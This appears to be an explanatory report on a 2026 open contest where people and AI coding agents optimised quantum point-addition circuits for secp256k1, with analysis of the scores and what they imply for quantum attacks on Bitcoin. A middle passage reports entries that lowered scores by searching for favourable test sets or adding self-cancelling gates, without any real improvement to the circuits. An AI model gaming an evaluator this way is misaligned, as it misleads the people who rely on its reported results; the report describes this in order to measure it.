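Contestants or their agents usually began a cycle by checking the leaderboard and downloading the latest accepted circuits. They compared each circuit with the one before it to see what had changed, then chose one to start from. They did not always choose the leader, because a circuit with a worse score could have more room for improvement.

An agent then suggested a change, such as running a comparison on fewer bits, and estimated how much it would save. It worked in a separate copy of the code, so a failed experiment could not damage the accepted version. It began with tests that needed little computation, on small numbers or single components, then tested the complete point addition, and ran the contest's evaluator last.

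If a circuit failed testing, the agent first worked out which of the evaluator's three checks had failed. It then traced the earliest failure to the smallest faulty component and repaired that before trying other settings. Otherwise, an agent could spend a long time adjusting settings to make up for a mistake it had not found.

Before submitting a promising circuit, contestants rebuilt it from a clean copy and rechecked the leaderboard in case somebody had overtaken them. They also recorded failed experiments and the assumptions behind them. An idea that failed in one circuit sometimes became useful after the design changed, and the notes let later agents return to it without repeating the other experiments.

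In *secp256k1 Point-Addition Challenge with Lumbda Attack*, the programmer foxhop describes working with an agent called blackops to compare six combinations of multiplication and inversion methods modulo 5, 11 and 251. The Toffoli counts ranged from 3,146 to 9,054 modulo 5, and from 24,176 to 167,984 modulo 251. The six combinations ranked in the same order for all three moduli, so a test on tiny numbers, which takes little computation, was enough to pick the best one.

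Small tests missed some memory problems that appeared only at the full 256-bit size. Comparing two simulators also failed to reveal a faulty circuit. foxhop ran the circuit on one simulator that used an ordinary processor and another that used a graphics card, and the results matched exactly, but in a separate test the circuit's inversion returned 0. The match showed only that both simulators had run the circuit in the same way. foxhop withdrew some earlier results that had relied on this check alone.

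### Tools, models and teams of agents

Long and colleagues name two coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Contestants used models from at least five families: GPT, Claude, Grok, GLM and Kimi. Some had a model from one family review the conclusions of a model from another, reasoning that the two were less likely to miss the same errors.

Both tools have a command that keeps an agent working towards a goal through many cycles. Contestants combined these commands with regular checks on whether the agent was still making progress, and redirected or stopped it if it wasn't.

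How long an agent works without stopping can depend on the tool. Bakouch (2026), in *the era of (auto) research*, describes a separate autoresearch experiment in which Claude Code stopped every nine or ten hours and reported that it could not beat the existing record. With nobody watching, it was idle about a third of the time. Codex almost never stopped or asked a question.

Contestants who ran several agents tended to organise them in one of two ways. Some had research agents suggest ideas and run small experiments, while an engineering agent turned the promising ideas into clean code. Others had a coordinating agent that gave each worker agent one narrow question and combined the answers.

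Both arrangements limited how much each agent had to read. A model bases its next step on the text it has read and written so far, including its own earlier mistakes, so contestants often gave each question to a fresh agent and asked only for a short conclusion. The agents used lists of ideas, logs and scoreboards to share what they had learned. Contestants also wrote "skills", which were instructions any agent could follow for recurring tasks such as looking for the cause of a phase error. They revised these when a new technique or kind of failure turned up.

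Some contestants assigned an agent to watch the leaderboard. It compared each new submission with the previous one, worked out which change had lowered the score, and judged whether the technique would work in other circuits. Many contestants kept developing their own designs and adopted a public technique only when it suited them, so the contest continued to produce more than one approach.

At least one contestant tried a different approach, using the evaluator to collect correct, efficient pieces of circuit and training a smaller model to produce similar ones. The model's performance levelled off and didn't improve when the contestant made the model larger, added reinforcement learning (training by reward) and had it reason for longer. Long and colleagues suggest that for this task, access to tools and repeated testing may matter more than the size of a model that imitates a fixed procedure.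 One failed attempt is weak evidence, though it fits how the successful contestants worked.

### What people contributed

People mostly left the repeated editing and testing to the agents. They decided whether to pursue fewer qubits, fewer gates or a lower score, and how much computing to use on each idea. They supplied knowledge of the subject and judged whether a better score reflected a better circuit. Some gave their agents only a broad goal, while others specified each agent's role, the stages of testing and how to combine the results.

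Contestants also noticed when a search had stalled. Karpathy's loop discards any change that fails to improve the score. A search that follows this rule strictly can get stuck, because a new design is often worse than the old one until someone has tuned it. Contestants therefore sometimes told their agents to rebuild a whole component and temporarily accept more qubits, more gates or even failed tests. Another tactic was to take an optimisation that did not work, identify the conditions it needed, and look for a way to meet them.

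foxhop's log shows how tuning can run out. More than 30 settings, tried singly and in pairs, could not lower the score below about 3.55 billion. foxhop and the agent then changed the design so that calculations could reuse registers that were sitting idle, and the score fell to 2.37 billion. The log usually credits "us" with such changes, so the person's ideas are hard to separate from the agent's. The score itself is also not comparable with those on the leaderboard. foxhop noted that circuits of this design still left scratch qubits uncleared, which the contest's evaluator does not allow.

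When progress on the leaderboard stalled, the next advance often came from a different person than the last one, and sometimes from a newcomer. Long and colleagues single out six people who worked with their agents to find several of the key techniques and plateau-breaking improvements: Theodore Pender, BitWonka, Bartosz Naskręcki, Joe Doyle, Matt Zweil and Gajesh Naik. Some of the six had a head start. Doyle works for Trail of Bits, which published the TrailMix circuits, and Naik had worked on the problem before the contest opened.

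But expertise was not essential. Clauday relays a post about a 23-year-old undergraduate with no training in quantum computing who halved the cost of the best published circuit, using a laptop, a $200 Codex subscription and a loop that ran overnight. The student is probably Gautham Anant, an undergraduate whom Coinlive credits with a twofold improvement before the launch.

### The connection the agents missed

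The change from Kaliski's method to record-and-replay inversion was one of the contest's largest steps, and the idea came from people. A Google paper had made the underlying method public in October 2025, but contestants used it only after Schrottenloher had applied it to elliptic curves. Long and colleagues found no sign in the contest's records that an agent had independently thought of applying the method to elliptic curves.

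They suggest several possible reasons. The earlier paper concerned a different problem and used different terms, so an agent searching for work on elliptic curves might not have recognised its relevance. Few people had joined yet, and they had not built good tools for searching the literature. The models may also have been unable to make the connection. The records don't show which of these reasons applied.

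This is weak evidence about the limits of AI, because Schrottenloher's paper appeared two days after the contest opened and contestants' agents had very little time to make the connection first. It would be stronger evidence if an agent had searched for months and still missed it. The connection was not obvious to people either. Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher on being the first to match Google's circuits, nearly eight months after the method became public and two months after Google announced its results.

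Progress was fast once the connection was public. On 8 June, one week after Schrottenloher's paper, the leading circuit had 1,300 qubits and 1,454,884 Toffoli gates, according to foxhop. Its score of 1.89 billion was about 30% below the 2.70 billion of the paper's low-gate circuit. foxhop also built the paper's more efficient way of doubling a number into their own circuit, and its Toffoli count fell by 26%. Long and colleagues found agents good at this kind of implementation work, at repeated experiments and at tracing local faults.

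Schrottenloher's low-gate circuit, a published design available almost from the beginning of the contest, had about a quarter of the starting circuit's score. By the data cutoff, contestants and their agents had taken the best score about 45% below his, which brought the total reduction to 86%, a 7.2-fold improvement. Some of the 45% reflects the contest's easier task.

### An idea from agents and people together

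Long and colleagues consider the ping-pong design the clearest case in which agents helped to develop a new structure. In this design, the two lowest bits of each number determine whether the circuit adds or subtracts. Earlier researchers had used such low-bit tests to avoid comparing long numbers in Euclid's algorithm, and record-and-replay inversion was public by then. The new part was combining these two techniques in a circuit that updates the two numbers in a fixed order.

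This replaced the core of the leading circuit, which goes well beyond adjusting settings. But it combined known ideas, and a person was involved. Long and colleagues attribute it to "an agent-mediated workflow", which doesn't specify whether the contestant or an agent first thought of combining those ideas.

They use "agent-identified" just as broadly, for any optimisation found, adapted, combined or developed in a process involving agents. The term does not mean that an agent invented the technique alone, that a model was its only author, or that the technique was new. The paper's catalogue of circuit techniques, "List of Agent-Identified Optimizations", includes Karatsuba's method, which mathematicians have known since the 1960s, and the grouped Euclidean steps, which were already in TrailMix.

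The company WarpSpeed claims that its AI improved itself and produced a circuit 2.5 times more efficient than Google's on the contest's benchmark, according to Quantum Zeitgeist. The evaluator can confirm a circuit's score, but not who or what designed it.

OpenAI had a similar problem with Parameter Golf, another open leaderboard contest in which people used coding agents. TokenFeed reports that OpenAI found the use of agents made submissions harder to review, and comments that it was no longer clearly defined who counted as a competitor.

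### Why the agents' share is unknown

The score fell quickly while people were using agents, but this doesn't show how much of the fall the agents caused. More than 100 people were working on a problem that had previously attracted a handful of specialists. They also had Google's tester, Schrottenloher's paper and TrailMix's open code, which had all appeared within a few months. With these resources but no agents, skilled programmers might have achieved much of the same improvement or very little of it.

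To find out how much the agents helped, the organisers would have had to assign contestants at random to work with or without them, and give everyone the same starting circuit, time and computing budget. Instead, contestants chose their own tools, goals and starting points, and many changed tools during the contest. The leaderboard listed the AI model that each contributor reported using, but there was no complete log of the instructions people gave or the hours they worked. A model that appears beside many successful entries may simply have been popular, or the best contestants may have preferred it.

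There is also no full record of failures, because contestants never submitted many of the designs they tried. For example, foxhop describes dozens of experiments, but that name is not in the paper's list of contributors. The public record could look much the same whether agents tried two bad ideas for every good one or a hundred.

A benchmark called NanoGPT-Bench, which does have human results for comparison, gives agents an AI research task on which people had made progress over several months. According to Backlist, Codex, Claude Code and Karpathy's autoresearch recovered only 9.3% of that progress and spent most of their effort tuning settings. The task is different, so the figure is only weak evidence of how agents would have done alone on point addition. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about crediting agents with everything that people achieve while using them.

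The people who assessed the contest had also run it or taken part in it, so they had an interest in presenting open autoresearch as a success. All four organisers are listed as authors of the paper. Jieyi Long, who led the writing, was a contestant, and the author list has a collective entry for every contributor it does not name. The paper states most of the limits on its evidence, and drafts were reviewed by Gidney and Tanuj Khattar, whose group at Google had set the mark that contestants were trying to beat. Anyone can rerun the evaluator on the published circuits. The account of how people and agents worked together is harder to check, because it rests largely on the prompts, logs and discussions that contestants chose to share.

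## September 2026: the published result and its limits

### Two percentages

In their paper of 9 September, Long and colleagues compare the best score at the data cutoff, 1.496 billion, with two earlier figures. That score is 86% below the 10.75 billion of the contest's starting circuit and 50% below the 2.993 billion of Google's low-gate circuit.

The 86% reduction depends heavily on the starting circuit, which used an old inversion method and scored 3.6 times as high as Google's. Contestants had to lower the score by 72% to match a result that Google had announced two months before the contest opened. They then halved the remaining score, which brought the total reduction to 86%. The 50% figure is therefore the better measure of their improvement on Google's work.

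The number is so round because Long and colleagues chose the data cutoff to match it. Contestants kept submitting circuits after 26 July, but the main analysis ends with the first accepted circuit to score less than half of Google's 2.993 billion. That circuit beat the halfway mark by 0.04%. The later ping-pong design scored 58% below Google's circuit.

The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026) appeared the next day. Its headline carefully limits the claim to a benchmark for a single operation. The article explains both comparisons and repeats the paper's warnings that the circuits are not an attack and that Google counted differently.

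Researchers from StarkWare took part in the contest, and its chief executive, Eli Ben-Sasson, told The Block that cutting "the cost of breaking Bitcoin's cryptography in half, in two months" should make everyone take notice. His description goes further than the paper, because the halved score is for adding a point that the circuit's designer knows in advance. The full attacks that need the fewest resources use a harder kind of addition, for which the reduction is between 35% and 41%, depending on how one counts Google's gates.

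### The comparison with Google

The contest's leading circuit uses 1,151 qubits and 1,299,453 Toffoli gates, both below the limits for each of Google's two circuits. Long and colleagues present this comparison only as context and do not claim formal dominance, because the circuits do not perform the same task under the same rules.

The contest supplies one of the two points as ordinary numbers. Some of the contestants' savings depend on this, so they can't be used in windowed addition. Google also published upper limits instead of exact counts, and its limits exclude the table lookups. Nobody outside Google can run its circuits on new inputs to see how often they fail.

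To deal with the first difference, Long and colleagues built a windowed variant of the leading circuit. The variant uses 16 address qubits to select a point from a table of 65,536. It loads the point's coordinates with a lookup and clears them by running the lookup backwards. Like the original, it holds the coordinates only during the three stages that use them, so it needs 1,162 qubits, only 11 more than the original.

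The gate count rises by 384,708, or about 30%, to 1,684,161. The increase is close to the total for six lookups, three forwards and three backwards, at about 65,536 gates each. The usual formula for a full attack includes only three lookups.

The variant takes the table's contents as input, so the same circuit works for multiples of G and of P. Address 0 selects the point at infinity, which has no coordinates, and the circuit then leaves the running total unchanged.

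Long and colleagues ran the variant on 100,000 random inputs that did not depend on the circuit, and it succeeded on 99.809% of them. The variant failed on 191 inputs, and the original failed on 192 of the same 100,000. Both failed on 162 inputs, so the lookups had no detectable effect on accuracy.

The table compares the circuits. Google's figures include three lookups and the 16 address qubits so that they are comparable with Schrottenloher's, which include both.

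| Circuit | Added point | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Qubits × gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, low-qubit | From a table | 1,191 | 2.90 million | 3.45 billion |
| Google, low-gate | From a table | 1,441 | 2.30 million | 3.31 billion |
| Schrottenloher, low-qubit | From a table | 1,208 | 2.59 million | 3.13 billion |
| Schrottenloher, low-gate | From a table | 1,462 | 2.06 million | 3.01 billion |
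| Contest leader at the data cutoff | Known in advance | 1,151 | 1.30 million | 1.50 billion |
| Windowed variant of the leader | From a table | 1,162 | 1.68 million | 1.96 billion |

The windowed variant's product is 41% below that of Google's low-gate circuit and 35% below that of Schrottenloher's. Long and colleagues leave the lookups out of Google's figures, which reduces the gap with Google's circuit to 35%. The variant is very likely a real improvement on all four earlier circuits because it has fewer qubits and fewer gates than any of them. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because Google's true counts may be lower than its upper limits.

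Counting only Toffoli gates also understates the resources a lookup needs. The table holds about 33.5 million bits, and the circuit needs many simpler gates to copy the right ones into memory. The variant's full list of operations is more than 23 times as long as the original's. The simpler gates take few resources under the surface code but could matter on other kinds of hardware. The full attacks based on Google's and Schrottenloher's circuits would use tables of the same size, so this weakness is not specific to the contest's design.

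### Approximate circuits

The contest's leading circuit fails on about one input in 520. Contestants accepted such failures because they could save gates by leaving out work that rarely affects the answer.

Carrying in addition is an example. The carry in 4,218 + 3 moves one place to the left and stops, while the carry in 9,999 + 1 travels the whole length of the number. In binary, a carry that reaches a stretch of random bits has an even chance of stopping at each one, so it travels more than 20 places about once in a million times. A circuit that follows each carry for only a short distance uses fewer gates and is nearly always right.

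Shor's algorithm tolerates this. Ivezic's *Why the Quantum Attack on ECC Keeps Getting Cheaper* (2026) explains that the algorithm needs to succeed only often enough for the repeating pattern to show up in the measurements. An attacker can also repeat a failed run.

Schrottenloher estimates that his circuits fail on at most about 1 input in 10,000. The leading circuit's failure rate is roughly 19 times that limit, so contestants got some of their savings by giving up accuracy, which the score does not measure directly.

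### Searching for a favourable test set

A circuit that fails on 0.192% of inputs should fail about 17 of the evaluator's 9,024 tests. The leading circuit passed them all because contestants could choose among test sets.

Each circuit carries a 48-bit label that has no effect on the calculation but changes all the test inputs, so contestants could try one label after another. If a circuit fails on a set of inputs, it usually does so early. For the leading circuit, the first failure would come after about 520 inputs on average.

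If a circuit fails on a fraction ε of all inputs, the chance that a random test set contains none of them is

(1 − ε)⁹⁰²⁴.

This falls very quickly as ε grows.

| Failure rate | Chance that a test set shows no failure |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2 in 5 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 8,300 |
| 0.192% (contest leader) | 1 in 34 million |
| 0.37% | 1 in 340 trillion |
| 1% | 1 in 2 × 10³⁹ |

There are 2⁴⁸ possible labels, or about 281 trillion. A circuit that failed on 0.37% of inputs would have roughly one label that let it pass. For a circuit that failed on 1%, the chance that any label would work is about 1 in 2⁸³. A contestant could make other harmless changes after running out of labels, but would still need to try more than 2¹²⁸ versions on average, which no computer could do. A clean result from the evaluator therefore rules out a 1% failure rate, but not a 0.2% rate.

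The same is true of Google's proof. Long and colleagues treat Google's circuits as if they never fail, so their comparison, if anything, favors Google.

The evaluator averages the number of Toffoli gates over the test inputs, so contestants could also lower a score by searching for a set of inputs that needed fewer gates, without improving the circuit. Long and colleagues classified 400 accepted changes and found that in 19 of them (4.8%), the contestant had only found a more favourable test set. About half of the changes they examined combined a new test set with a real change to the circuit. They also found an option in the archive for adding gates that cancel each other out, which changes the reported count but not what the circuit does.

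In *Why the Quantum Attack on ECC Keeps Getting Cheaper*, Ivezic calls the rules unusually strict and writes that the contest "rejects accounting tricks". The evaluator does reject circuits that leave scratch qubits uncleared or phases uncorrected. But it accepted those 19 changes, so a small improvement on the leaderboard did not always mean a better circuit.

### The retest on common inputs

To find out how much of the improvement came from favourable test sets, Long and colleagues ran 42 accepted entries, about one in ten of those up to 20 July, on the same 50,000 random inputs. No contestant could have picked a label to suit these inputs.

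For each circuit, they estimated the probability p of getting the right sum and calculated a retry-adjusted score:

adjusted score = Q × T / p.

An operation that works with probability p takes 1/p attempts on average to succeed once, so a circuit that worked half the time would have an adjusted score twice its original score. The contest's circuits worked nearly all the time, so their adjusted scores were close to the original scores, which fell from about 10.7 billion to 1.5 billion across the 42 entries.

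The circuit that led at the data cutoff came too late to be included in this sample, but adjusting for its 192 failures in 100,000 inputs raises its score only from 1.496 billion to 1.499 billion. The windowed variant's adjusted score is 1.961 billion. Searching for favourable test sets let imperfect circuits onto the leaderboard, but it accounts for very little of the 86%.

The adjustment is meant for comparing circuits and doesn't describe how an attack would run. An attacker can't detect a failed point addition in the middle of Shor's algorithm, so they can't repeat just that addition and have to wait for the end of the run. The success rates in the 42-entry retest count only wrong sums as failures. Long and colleagues recorded faults in scratch memory and phase separately. Their tests on 100,000 inputs are stricter because they count any kind of failure.

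Two of the contest's other notable circuits have less evidence behind them than the one that scored 1.496 billion. The ping-pong design, whose score of 1.259 billion is the lowest in the paper, and the 825-qubit circuit have both passed the contest's own tests. But Long and colleagues report no failure rate for either on independent inputs, and no one has demonstrated a windowed version of either.

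### How errors add up over 28 additions

Long and colleagues also estimated how the contest's progress would affect a whole attack. They added 16 qubits and three lookups to each circuit and multiplied by the 28 windowed additions:

28 × (Q + 16) × (T + 3 × 2¹⁶).

For the starting circuit, this comes to about 318 billion. Over the sampled entries, the estimate falls from roughly 320 billion to 50 billion. The percentage reduction is slightly smaller than for the contest score, because the lookups need the same resources however much the rest of the circuit improves.

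Long and colleagues used the formula for the sampled entries instead of building a windowed version of each circuit. The windowed variant they did build suggests that the formula's estimates are slightly too low. Its 1,162 qubits and 28 × 1,684,161 gates give a product of 54.8 billion, compared with 48.9 billion from the formula for the original circuit. The corresponding product for Google's low-gate circuit is 92.7 billion.

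Errors matter more here than in a single addition, because one wrong sum carries through all the later ones. The chance that at least one of 28 additions fails can't exceed the sum of their individual chances, whether or not the failures are related. With a failure rate of 0.191% per addition, that limit is

28 × 0.191% = 5.3%.

Repeating failed runs would add nearly 6% to the attacker's expected work and raise the variant's product from 54.8 billion to about 57.9 billion. That is still a little over 37% below Google's, even if Google's circuit never fails.

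Long and colleagues found several stretches of the contest in which this effect shrank or reversed improvements. Suppose a contestant lowered the score by 1% with a shortcut that raised the failure rate of each addition from 0.15% to 0.20%. The upper bound on the failure rate of the whole attack would rise from 4.2% to 5.6%, adding about 1.5% to the expected work. The attack would then take slightly more work overall, despite the better score.

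The paper describes the calculation as a sensitivity analysis. It assumes that failure rates on random, definite inputs carry over to a quantum computer working on a superposition, and it leaves out the separately recorded faults in scratch memory and phase. It shows how strongly small errors could affect the estimate, but does not predict how often an attack would fail.

### What is still missing

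Nobody in the contest built a complete attack circuit. The windowed variant performs one addition, while a full attack would have to join 28 such additions, each with its own table, and add the Fourier transform and the final processing on an ordinary computer. Long and colleagues name this as the next step and make no claims about a full attack until someone has assembled and tested one.

They tested short sequences of four calls, using tables of up to 32 entries, and confirmed that the circuit cleared its scratch memory after each call. Those tests used definite addresses. They did not directly simulate addresses in superposition on an ordinary computer, but the linearity of quantum operations implies that the variant works for those too. The circuit still fails in the few, extremely rare cases that the contest excluded.

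The paper does not estimate physical qubits or running time, although Babbush and colleagues gave both for their circuits. Compared with Google's low-qubit circuit, the windowed variant needs only about 2% fewer logical qubits, but it would reduce the Toffoli gates in a full attack from 81 million to 47 million. The halved score therefore does not mean that a machine half the size would be enough. The attack would be shorter, however, if the machine performed Toffoli gates at the same rate.

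There is also no proof that the circuits are correct on all inputs, and the leading circuit is known to fail on some. It failed on 192 of 100,000 random inputs, so its true failure rate is very probably between 0.16% and 0.22%. An attacker would need to know little more than that average. The lack of a proof matters more for the 825-qubit circuit, whose failure rate has not been measured this way.

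Long and colleagues also claim only to have found the lowest score they knew of at the data cutoff, not the best possible circuit. When the leading circuits had just under 1,200 qubits, Ivezic expected progress to flatten out. A point on the curve has two 256-bit coordinates, so a circuit that stores both needs at least 512 qubits. Ivezic also argues that the number of gates in a full attack must grow at least as fast as the cube of the key length.

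The first limit is sound for circuits that store a point this way, but the second is not a proven minimum. It assumes that the work of a multiplication grows with the square of the length of the numbers, but the work grows more slowly when Karatsuba's method is applied repeatedly. Progress also had not levelled off by the time the paper appeared, since the ping-pong design had lowered the score by almost 15% in a single step.

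## September to December 2026: what the lower estimate means for Bitcoin

### From logical to physical qubits

The contest counted logical qubits, but an attacker would have to build the machine from physical ones. In the surface code, a logical qubit is a square patch of d × d physical qubits, plus d² − 1 more that check them for errors. Larger patches correct more errors. When about one physical operation in a thousand fails, a common rule of thumb puts the chance of a logical error in each round of checks at

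0.1 / 10^((d + 1)/2),

so adding 2 to d makes logical errors ten times rarer.

If 1,200 logical qubits have to last for 15 minutes, with a round of checks every microsecond, there are about 10¹² opportunities for an error. For the run to succeed nine times in ten, the chance of an error at each opportunity has to be about 10⁻¹³. The rule then gives d = 23, which means 1,057 physical qubits for each logical qubit and nearly 1.3 million in total. The machine also needs room to prepare the special states that Toffoli gates use up.

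Babbush and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits would be enough to attack Bitcoin signatures, or about 400 for each logical qubit. The best earlier estimate was about 9 million. Chippr Robotics' *The Quantum Threat to Cryptocurrency is Closer Than You Think* lists the assumptions behind the lower figure, including a denser way of storing logical qubits, a standard chip layout in which each physical qubit connects to four neighbours, and a control system that reacts within 10 microseconds.

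The length of the attack depends largely on the reaction time, which is how long the machine takes to measure some qubits, process the results and select its next operation. It has to do this for each Toffoli gate. At 10 microseconds per gate, 90 million gates take 15 minutes and 70 million take just under 12. The contest's windowed variant, which needs about 47 million gates for a full attack, would take just under 8 minutes.

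The shorter run hardly changes the size of the machine. A computation that lasts half as long can tolerate twice the error rate in each round of checks. By the rule of thumb, this lowers d from 23 to about 22.4, which saves about 5% of the physical qubits.

Reducing the number of logical qubits has a larger effect. Ivezic tested a claim that October's 893-qubit contest circuit would need 25% fewer physical qubits. The circuit has 24% fewer logical qubits than Google's low-qubit circuit, so the claim is plausible if the whole machine shrinks in proportion. But the size of the areas that prepare states for Toffoli gates depends on how fast the machine runs, so these areas don't necessarily shrink when the circuit uses fewer qubits.

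Real chips also have faulty qubits. *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* (Ivezic, 2026) points out that Gidney's estimate of a million qubits for breaking RSA assumes a chip with no defects. A manufacturer would have to make more qubits than such an estimate states, or find a way to work around the broken ones.

### Smaller machines that take longer

Google's estimate is for superconducting qubits, which are fast but normally interact only with their neighbours on a chip. Neutral atoms and trapped ions are slower, but a machine can move them so that distant qubits interact. This makes it practical to use error-correcting codes that pack many logical qubits into one block. Madelyn Cain and colleagues estimated in 2026 that 10,000 to 26,000 atoms would be enough to break a 256-bit key, although the attack would take days even with the larger number.

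IonQ, a company that builds trapped-ion computers, published a comparable design in September. *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days* (Häner, Tripier and colleagues, 2026) starts from Schrottenloher's circuits and reduces the full attack to about 1,450 logical qubits and 40 million Toffoli gates. The attack would need an estimated 19,397 physical qubits, about 13 per logical qubit. Each run would take 25.7 days, an average of about 56 milliseconds per Toffoli gate, with a 63% chance of success. An attacker who repeated failed runs would need about 41 days per key on average.

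Much of their work was making the gates faster. A new method of preparing and using the special states made a gate equivalent to the Toffoli 31 times faster. The design also recycles some of the helper qubits and replaces ions lost during the run.

Multiplying IonQ's logical qubit count by its gate count gives about 58 billion, close to the 54.8 billion for the contest's windowed variant. IonQ submitted its paper on 8 September, one day before the date on the contest's paper. Both efforts drew on Schrottenloher's design, and their similar results make it more likely that the lower estimate is sound. IonQ's figures also cover a complete attack, whereas the contest's come from multiplying the resources for a single addition.

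In October, the company Alice & Bob published an estimate for superconducting cat qubits. According to Whale Alert's *Quantum research says a fault-tolerant computer with about 30,000 qubits could break* (2026), the attack would take 29,588 physical qubits and 61.8 minutes. The 2023 estimate for the same kind of hardware was 126,133 qubits and nine hours.

| Estimate | Hardware | Physical qubits | Time for one run |
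|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues | Superconducting | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| Cain and colleagues | Neutral atoms | 10,000–26,000 | Days or longer |
| Häner and colleagues | Trapped ions | 19,397 | 25.7 days |
| Alice & Bob | Cat qubits | 29,588 | 62 minutes |

These totals are hard to compare because superconducting qubits, atoms and ions are not equally difficult to build and control. Google, IonQ and Alice & Bob also made their estimates for the kind of hardware they are developing. IonQ, which sells quantum security products as well as computers, presented its result as a sign that organisations urgently need to replace their cryptography.

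Babbush and colleagues acknowledge that other codes could bring the total below 100,000 physical qubits. They still prefer the surface code because researchers understand it better, and they think it is likely to be more feasible.

### What existing machines can do

All four designs are far beyond existing hardware. *Why the Quantum Attack on ECC Keeps Getting Cheaper* gives the record for verified logical qubits as about 96, set by the company QuEra in January 2026. The contest's windowed variant needs about 12 times as many, and they would have to work reliably through tens of millions of Toffoli gates. Ivezic considers long continuous operation and fast enough error correction to be among the capabilities furthest from being demonstrated.

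In April 2026, the company Project Eleven announced that a researcher had broken a 15-bit elliptic-curve key on a publicly accessible quantum computer. It awarded the researcher its QDay Prize of one bitcoin, then worth about $77,000, and described the result as a 512-fold jump from the previous demonstration.

Gidney (2026), in *The predictable failure of the QDay Prize*, argues that the quantum computer contributed nothing. Yuval Adam, a GitHub user, replaced its output with random numbers and got results he could not tell apart from the originals.

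This can happen because a 15-bit key has at most 32,768 possible values, and an ordinary computer tests every candidate key that the measurements yield. 30,000 random guesses would have about a 60% chance of including the right key. Guessing has practically no chance of finding a 256-bit key, so success with small keys provides almost no evidence about the threat to Bitcoin.

A year earlier, Gidney had turned down an invitation to enter and warned the organisers about this problem. He also objected that the contest would measure the wrong thing. Current machines make about one error per thousand gates, and an attack on a real key needs billions of gates of all kinds, so it needs error correction. Contestants would have to use circuits without error correction, whose requirements grow in a completely different way.

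He found no fault with the winning circuit, which followed the 2017 design by Roetteler and colleagues. The mistake was failing to check that the method stopped working without the quantum computer. The organisers accepted his criticism the next day.

Hardware has improved even though the demonstration failed. Gidney says gate error rates have fallen from around 10% to around 0.1% since 1996.

### Three readings of the result

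Ben-Sasson of StarkWare drew the strongest conclusion from the contest, telling The Block that "every timeline anyone has quoted you for Q-Day needs to be cut too". Q-Day is the day when a quantum computer can first break keys in use. StarkWare's main product is a proof system that relies on hash functions instead of elliptic curves, so the company could benefit if blockchains moved away from elliptic curves.

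A lower estimate should bring Q-Day forward, but by much less than half the remaining time. If the largest quantum computer doubled in size every year, halving the physical qubits an attack needs would bring the date forward by one year, whether it had been five years away or twenty. The contest's windowed variant has about 2% fewer logical qubits than Google's low-qubit circuit, and its shorter run would save up to another 5% of the physical qubits. At that growth rate, these savings together would bring the date forward by five or six weeks. If the 893-qubit circuit really saved 25%, it would bring the date forward by about five months.

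This calculation assumes that the main obstacle is building a large enough machine. If builders could do that but couldn't keep the machine running for long, reducing the number of gates would matter more. A forecast that already allowed for better circuits might not need to change.

Jieyi Long does not think an attack is imminent, but he told The Block that the matter is urgent "because the remedy takes years and cannot be applied retroactively". If Bitcoin needs five years to replace its signatures, its users have to start five years before the first attack, and nobody knows when that will be. An upgrade won't recover coins that have already been stolen.

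Long, the chief technology officer of the blockchain company Theta Labs, is the paper's lead writer, so he has a reason to present the result as important. But his argument depends very little on how far the score fell, and would have been nearly as strong with Google's estimate from March.

Ivezic, whose firm advises organisations on preparing for quantum computers, expected the circuits' qubit counts to level off as they approached his estimated minimum of about 512 logical qubits. He concluded that the uncertainty about Q-Day now comes almost entirely from the hardware.

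Later contest results support only part of this view. No published circuit uses fewer than his minimum of 512 qubits. But the contest's 813-qubit circuit has since closed about 55% of the gap between Google's 1,175 and that minimum, so there was more room for improvement than "flattening" suggests.

Ivezic also argued that using fewer qubits makes the attack longer and therefore harder to run. This is true of the 825-qubit circuit, which needs 489 million Toffoli gates for a single addition. But the 893-qubit circuit went 43% of the way to his minimum without exceeding Google's gate limit, so contestants had found a way to save qubits without lengthening the computation nearly as much as he expected.

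His conclusion about hardware is stronger. Even a 512-qubit attack would need more than five times as many logical qubits as QuEra's record, and a machine that can run far longer than any existing one. Better circuits can bring Q-Day somewhat closer, but an attack is impossible until hardware improves enormously.

### Which coins an attacker could reach

Shor's algorithm needs the public key, which Bitcoin doesn't always reveal. Many addresses contain only a hash of the key, a short fingerprint that nobody knows how to reverse. The owner reveals the key when spending the coins, so the hash no longer protects any coins left at that address. Some of the oldest coins use a format called pay-to-public-key, which puts the full key on the blockchain.

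An advisory board at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase estimated in June that about 7 million bitcoin sat in exposed addresses, according to The Block. *Could AI Crack Bitcoin's Locks?* (Stone, 2026) cites the data company Glassnode's figure of 6.26 million, or about 31% of the supply.

Babbush and colleagues call an attack on these coins an "at-rest" attack. The public key stays visible for years, so even a machine that takes a month to find the private key has enough time. IonQ's design could carry out this kind of attack, but at 41 days per key it would break only about nine keys a year, so the thief would have to choose valuable addresses.

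An "on-spend" attack has to be much faster. When someone spends coins from a hashed address, the transaction reveals the public key and waits in a public queue until a miner adds it to a block. An attacker would have to find the private key during that wait and send a competing transaction that moves the coins elsewhere.

Bitcoin blocks arrive at irregular intervals averaging about ten minutes, and the chance that none arrives within t minutes is about e^(−t/10). That chance is 31% for an attack lasting just under 12 minutes and 46% for one lasting just under 8 minutes, the time the contest's gate count would imply at Google's assumed speed. It is about 1 in 500 for Alice & Bob's 62-minute attack. The contest's reduction in gates therefore matters more for coins in transit than for coins at rest, provided someone builds a fast machine.

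Babbush and colleagues conclude that a superconducting machine could finish within the average interval, because an attacker can prepare part of the calculation before seeing the public key. In the meantime, owners could reduce the risk by never reusing keys and sending transactions to miners privately. These measures would not protect coins whose keys are already public.

A quantum computer of this kind would not let its owner take over Bitcoin mining. Mining relies on hash functions, which Shor's algorithm does not help attack. Babbush and colleagues consider it infeasible to attack mining with Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method.

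### Replacing the signatures

Cryptographers have already developed signature schemes that they expect to withstand quantum computers. The US standards agency NIST has standardised several. Some smaller blockchains, including the Quantum Resistant Ledger, rely entirely on such cryptography, and Algorand, Solana and the XRP Ledger have tried it in early deployments.

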